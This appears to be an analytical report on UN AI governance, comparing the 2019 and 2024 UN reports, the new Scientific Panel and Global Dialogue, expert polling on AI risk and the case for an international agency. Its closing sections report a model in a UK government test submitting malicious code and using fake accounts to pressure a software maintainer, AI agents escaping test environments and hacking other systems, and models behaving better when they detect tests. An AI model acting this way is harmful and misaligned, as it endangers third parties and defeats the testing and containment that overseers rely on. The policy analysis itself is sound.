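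| Frequency of reports | Yearly report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Yearly report, plus thematic briefs when members see a need |
| Mandate of policy dialogue | Share good practice, voluntarily share incidents, discuss the Scientific Panel's reports | Share good practice and lessons, hear the Scientific Panel's report; no explicit role in sharing incidents |
| Frequency of policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
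| Military AI | Civilian focus for the AI office; possible disarmament input to the dialogue | Outside the remit of both bodies |

### Objections and replies

At the February vote, the United States called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Associated Press, US representative Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate" and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies. She also complained that the members had not been chosen transparently.

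The charge of dictating is hard to reconcile with resolution 79/325, which bars the Scientific Panel from prescribing policy and has the Global Dialogue end in a co-chairs' summary that commits nobody. The worry about where the process might lead has a stronger basis. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, and shared understandings sometimes become rules. The complaint about transparency also has some force, because UN bodies reviewed the candidates and governments had little time to consider them. The United States also wanted the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", which include international peace and security, but resolution 79/325 keeps both bodies away from military AI, the part of the subject closest to that mission.

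China takes nearly the opposite view. At the Global Dialogue, its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance and called for a focus on capacity building, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides. This appeals to governments that dislike depending on American companies, and it suits China, whose own companies sell AI abroad. The Group of 77 shares China's interest in capacity building and regretted that the February vote was held. It mainly wants developing countries to help shape AI governance from the start. The two bodies give these countries seats and a yearly meeting, but hardly any new money.

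Critics also say the new bodies duplicate existing work. The OECD studies AI policy, the ITU and UNESCO hold their own AI meetings, and Bengio already chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government had commissioned. The Advisory Body expected this objection and wanted the Scientific Panel to build on such work. Its better argument was that every UN member state can take part in the Global Dialogue. The Scientific Panel also covers AI's benefits and social effects, not just safety. Bengio's involvement in both projects should limit repetition, but it also means that two supposedly separate assessments share a leading author.

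Critics who find the new bodies too weak can point out that neither can inspect a company, set a rule or compel a government to answer a question. The Advisory Body had already argued that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ too much. It considered a stronger international agency but did not recommend one. The IPCC cannot compel anyone either, yet its findings have shaped climate negotiations for decades. That influence took years to build, and the new bodies may not have as long. Under resolution 79/325, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

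## How much attention did each report pay to the dangers of advanced AI?

Neither report made catastrophic danger from advanced AI a main subject. "The Age of Digital Interdependence" did not discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that nobody can stop or correct. "Governing AI for Humanity" mentioned the fear but focused on the next few years, and acknowledged that governments might need a much stronger institution if the dangers grew.

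### AI in the 2019 report

*The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, mostly discusses AI as software that makes or supports decisions about people. Such software learns from past cases, so it can repeat the prejudices of the people who decided them. In Recommendation 3C, the Panel asked designers to build "autonomous intelligent systems" whose decisions people could explain, and to keep humans accountable for their use. Audits and certification schemes would check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, but the recommendation did not specify who would conduct the audits or any penalty for failing them.

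The same recommendation opposed autonomous weapons: "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." Elsewhere the 2019 Panel worried about deepfakes and attackers using AI to break into computers. It also said that technological breakthroughs could shift the balance of power between states. In nearly all these cases, the danger comes from a person who misuses a system or builds it carelessly. The 2019 Panel did not consider that a system might work well and pursue something its makers never wanted.

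People were already discussing catastrophic risks from AI when "The Age of Digital Interdependence" came out in 2019. A note in the report cites the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles that AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in 2017. One calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, but the report cites the document only as a source on values.

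The date of "The Age of Digital Interdependence" probably explains most of the omission. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, whose main achievement was writing a few plausible paragraphs, four months earlier. The OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in May 2019, did not discuss loss of control either, although they dealt only with AI. The 2019 report's broad mandate explains why AI received so little space, but it explains less of the omission, because the Panel was still willing to discuss grave dangers that governments already took seriously, such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

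### Control and extinction in the 2024 report

"Governing AI for Humanity" says that no one understands AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". This is a strong statement for a UN document, but the report uses it only to argue that AI needs global governance and that decision makers should answer for systems they do not understand. It does not consider what might happen if a much more capable system were equally hard to control.

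*Governing AI for Humanity* mentions extinction briefly, as a fear that members of the Advisory Body heard in their consultations. Some people they met expected boundless benefits, while others were "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". The Advisory Body said it did not know which future was more likely and would focus on "near-term opportunities and risks". A footnote cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several members of the Advisory Body had signed that statement, including Zeng Yi, Jaan Tallinn and co-chair James Manyika, so the brief treatment does not mean that everyone in the group dismissed the danger. A text that had to satisfy most of the 39 members was unlikely to express as much concern as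 the most worried of them felt.

According to the United Nations, Guterres said in his launch message that AI came with "immediate and long-term risks", and he backed all seven recommendations. None of the seven deals specifically with the long-term risks.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The Advisory Body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand", because the technology and its uses change too quickly. It grouped examples by who or what could suffer harm:

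- individuals, through manipulation, surveillance, wrong diagnoses or lost opportunities in education and work
- politics and society, through discrimination, disinformation or declining trust in institutions
- the economy, through concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology, or too much or too little use of AI
- the environment, through heavy use of energy, water and minerals.

This approach was meant to move policymakers from asking what a risk is to asking who faces it, where, and who should be accountable. The Advisory Body used the example of children, who it said generate a third of all data. General rules on privacy and safety may overlook a child's right to disengage from addictive products, or the effects of AI on emotional development over many years. Starting from the child brings up these concerns, which a list of technical failures would probably have missed, and leads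 to specific measures, such as requiring developers to assess a system's impact on children before they release it. Underuse of AI also counts as a risk under this approach, which matters to a country whose hospitals cannot afford a useful tool.

Identifying the most vulnerable group works less well for a danger to everybody. It would do little to prevent people from losing control of a powerful AI system, for example. The Advisory Body's list includes "loss of human autonomy" among the harms to individuals, alongside nudging and discrimination, but has no entry for humanity as a whole.

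*Governing AI for Humanity* sorts risks by who is harmed, so risks with different causes can be grouped together. A power cut may harm the same hospital patients whether a criminal used AI to attack the grid or an AI agent caused the failure by mistake, but preventing the first takes better security and preventing the second takes better control of the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Its categories would be more useful to a government deciding what to require of developers, while the Advisory Body's list would be more useful for deciding whom to protect first.

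### The poll of 348 experts

The Advisory Body commissioned the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the UN billed in its catalogue entry for the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's report as "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". The Technology Envoy's office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 experts from 68 countries answered. They rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The results for individual harms varied widely:

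| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Harms to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
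| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The category of unintended autonomous actions included loss of human control and deception by AI agents, but not weapons. Its low ranking is the report's best evidence for concentrating on other risks, but that evidence is weak because the question covered only the eighteen months from May 2024 to November 2025. An expert who thought loss of control was the worst danger, but expected it in 2030, could honestly answer "not concerned". The short period made experts more likely to report concern about disinformation and autonomous weapons, which were already in use. The poll also did not ask how bad each harm might be.

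In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers about the longer term for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey also covered a different population, as all the researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The two surveys are compatible, since many people could expect little trouble from autonomous systems by 2025 and a serious chance of disaster later.

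Only 14 per cent of the Advisory Body's experts were "not concerned" about unintended autonomous actions within 18 months. Another 26 per cent were "somewhat concerned", an answer that the headline figure excludes. Of those who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named AI agents, which would later cause trouble, as a trend that could have surprising or significant effects by 2025.

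Experts from Western Europe, North America and a few allied countries gave unintended autonomous actions an average of 2.95 on a scale of 1 to 5, while experts from the rest of the world gave them 3.28. This was one of the largest regional gaps among the 14 harms, and it is surprising because people sometimes describe loss of control as a preoccupation of rich countries. A UN body could therefore have pressed the issue without neglecting developing countries.

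The sample limits all these results. The envoy's office invited people from its own network and the Advisory Body's, then added others through referrals. Half the respondents came from the Western group, including 72 from the United States. Fourteen came from China. About three-quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology, and only a little over a third in training or developing AI. The technical experts were better placed to judge how soon AI agents would work, though not necessarily how much social harm AI would do.

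### Autonomous weapons

The Advisory Body went further than the 2019 Panel on weapons. It wrote that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and asked for clear "red lines" around unlawful uses, including AI that selects and attacks targets by itself. It warned of new arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. It also said that states should require manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews, and should control military AI until the end of its working life so that retired systems do not reach criminals or terrorists.

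The Advisory Body counted 120 member states that supported a new treaty. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations finished by 2026, and the Advisory Body urged governments to act on that call. But it made this appeal in a box in the introduction, not among its seven recommendations.

Governments missed the deadline. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Diplomats have moved very slowly on the danger that both groups treated most firmly, even with majority support.

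### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

In June 2023 Guterres said he favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of such an agency. It declined because its consultations had convinced it that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that governments could carry out within about a year.

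The Advisory Body called the powers it was leaving aside "harder functions". They include monitoring, verification and enforcement, as well as developing and implementing norms, holding those responsible to account, providing remedies for harm, and responding to emergencies. An agency with these powers might investigate incidents, watch for AI systems that threaten peace, and check whether countries keep their promises.

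The members then compared several existing institutions, including the IAEA. Countries accept the IAEA's safeguards in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. The agency can inspect because nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. This objection to an IAEA-style agency is weaker for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, because training them takes large and costly data centres. An inspector could find those more easily than a copy of a finished model.

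"Governing AI for Humanity" also gave two other examples of enforcement, both unlike nuclear inspection. The UN's civil aviation agency sets safety standards that states enforce by restricting access to their markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money-laundering, has no treaty. Its members review each other's rules, and countries or companies that fall short lose reputation. The report treated the task force as a model, although it was founded in 1989 by the G7, the kind of small club whose dominance of AI governance the report criticised.

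The chapter also gives signs that should prompt governments to think again:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the use of systems that investigators cannot trace to a person, company or state
- indications of "superintelligence", which the Advisory Body said was absent from the AI of 2024.

"Governing AI for Humanity" gave no tests for any of them and left the decision to member states. Until they decided, it suggested a "watching brief", under which the Scientific Panel might commission research on the question for its quarterly digests. Member states later dropped the digests from the panel's duties.

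"Governing AI for Humanity" warned that because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that wait for a threat to appear may respond too late. That is a large part of the case for an agency, though the report said nobody had made that case. Its own history of chemical weapons suggests how long agreement can take when governments wait. States agreed the first limits in 1899 but did not agree a full convention until 1993, and they fought a world war with poison gas in between.

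### Did it underplay extreme risks?

Four months before the final report, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argued in *Science* that existing AI governance initiatives lacked the means to prevent misuse and recklessness and barely addressed autonomous systems. It called for governments to be ready to license the most powerful systems, restrict their autonomy and halt development when dangerous abilities appeared. None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would have met these demands, so the criticism applies to its report as well. The Advisory Body also limited itself to near-term risks "based on science", treating uncertainty about later dangers as a reason to say less about them, although a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation.

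The political case for the approach in "Governing AI for Humanity" is stronger. The United States opposed even a Scientific Panel with no power over anyone, so it is hard to believe that governments would have accepted international inspectors in 2024. Proposing an agency might also have led them to reject the more modest proposals. Many developing countries had little reason to accept controls on a technology they could hardly use. The IAEA offered such countries help with nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards. The Advisory Body's proposed fund and capacity network could have provided the help in a similar bargain for AI, but it didn't propose any safeguards in return.

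"Governing AI for Humanity" gave frontier AI some attention. It called for early talks on "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions", which would have covered the point at which a developer should stop or add protections. On balance, the decision not to demand an agency in 2024 was defensible, but the thin discussion of why one might be needed is harder to defend, because a few pages on loss of control would have required nothing of governments.

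### The judgement in 2026

The second edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems still lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before. This undermines the audits that the 2019 Panel wanted, because a certificate is weak evidence of how a system behaves in use if the system behaves better when tested.

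When the Scientific Panel announced its September brief, it wrote that key risk factors for loss of control had come together in 2026. Those risk factors don't amount to an actual loss of control, but the panel clearly didn't consider the subject remote.

In a test that July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet, so ordinary users would not have had access to the same system. But when the testers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

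Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026.

These events do not meet the condition about untraceable systems, because the testers and companies knew whose agents were responsible. They come much closer to meeting the condition about containment, which required only "the prospect" of systems that nobody can contain. That prospect is hard to dismiss now that agents have left their test environments. By the Advisory Body's own standard, governments have good reason to reconsider an agency, although the political obstacle remains.

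On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request goes beyond the seven recommendations he endorsed in 2024. A framework could consist only of principles, but independent overseers would need access to companies' systems and the right to report what they found. The Advisory Body had put off these monitoring and verification powers.
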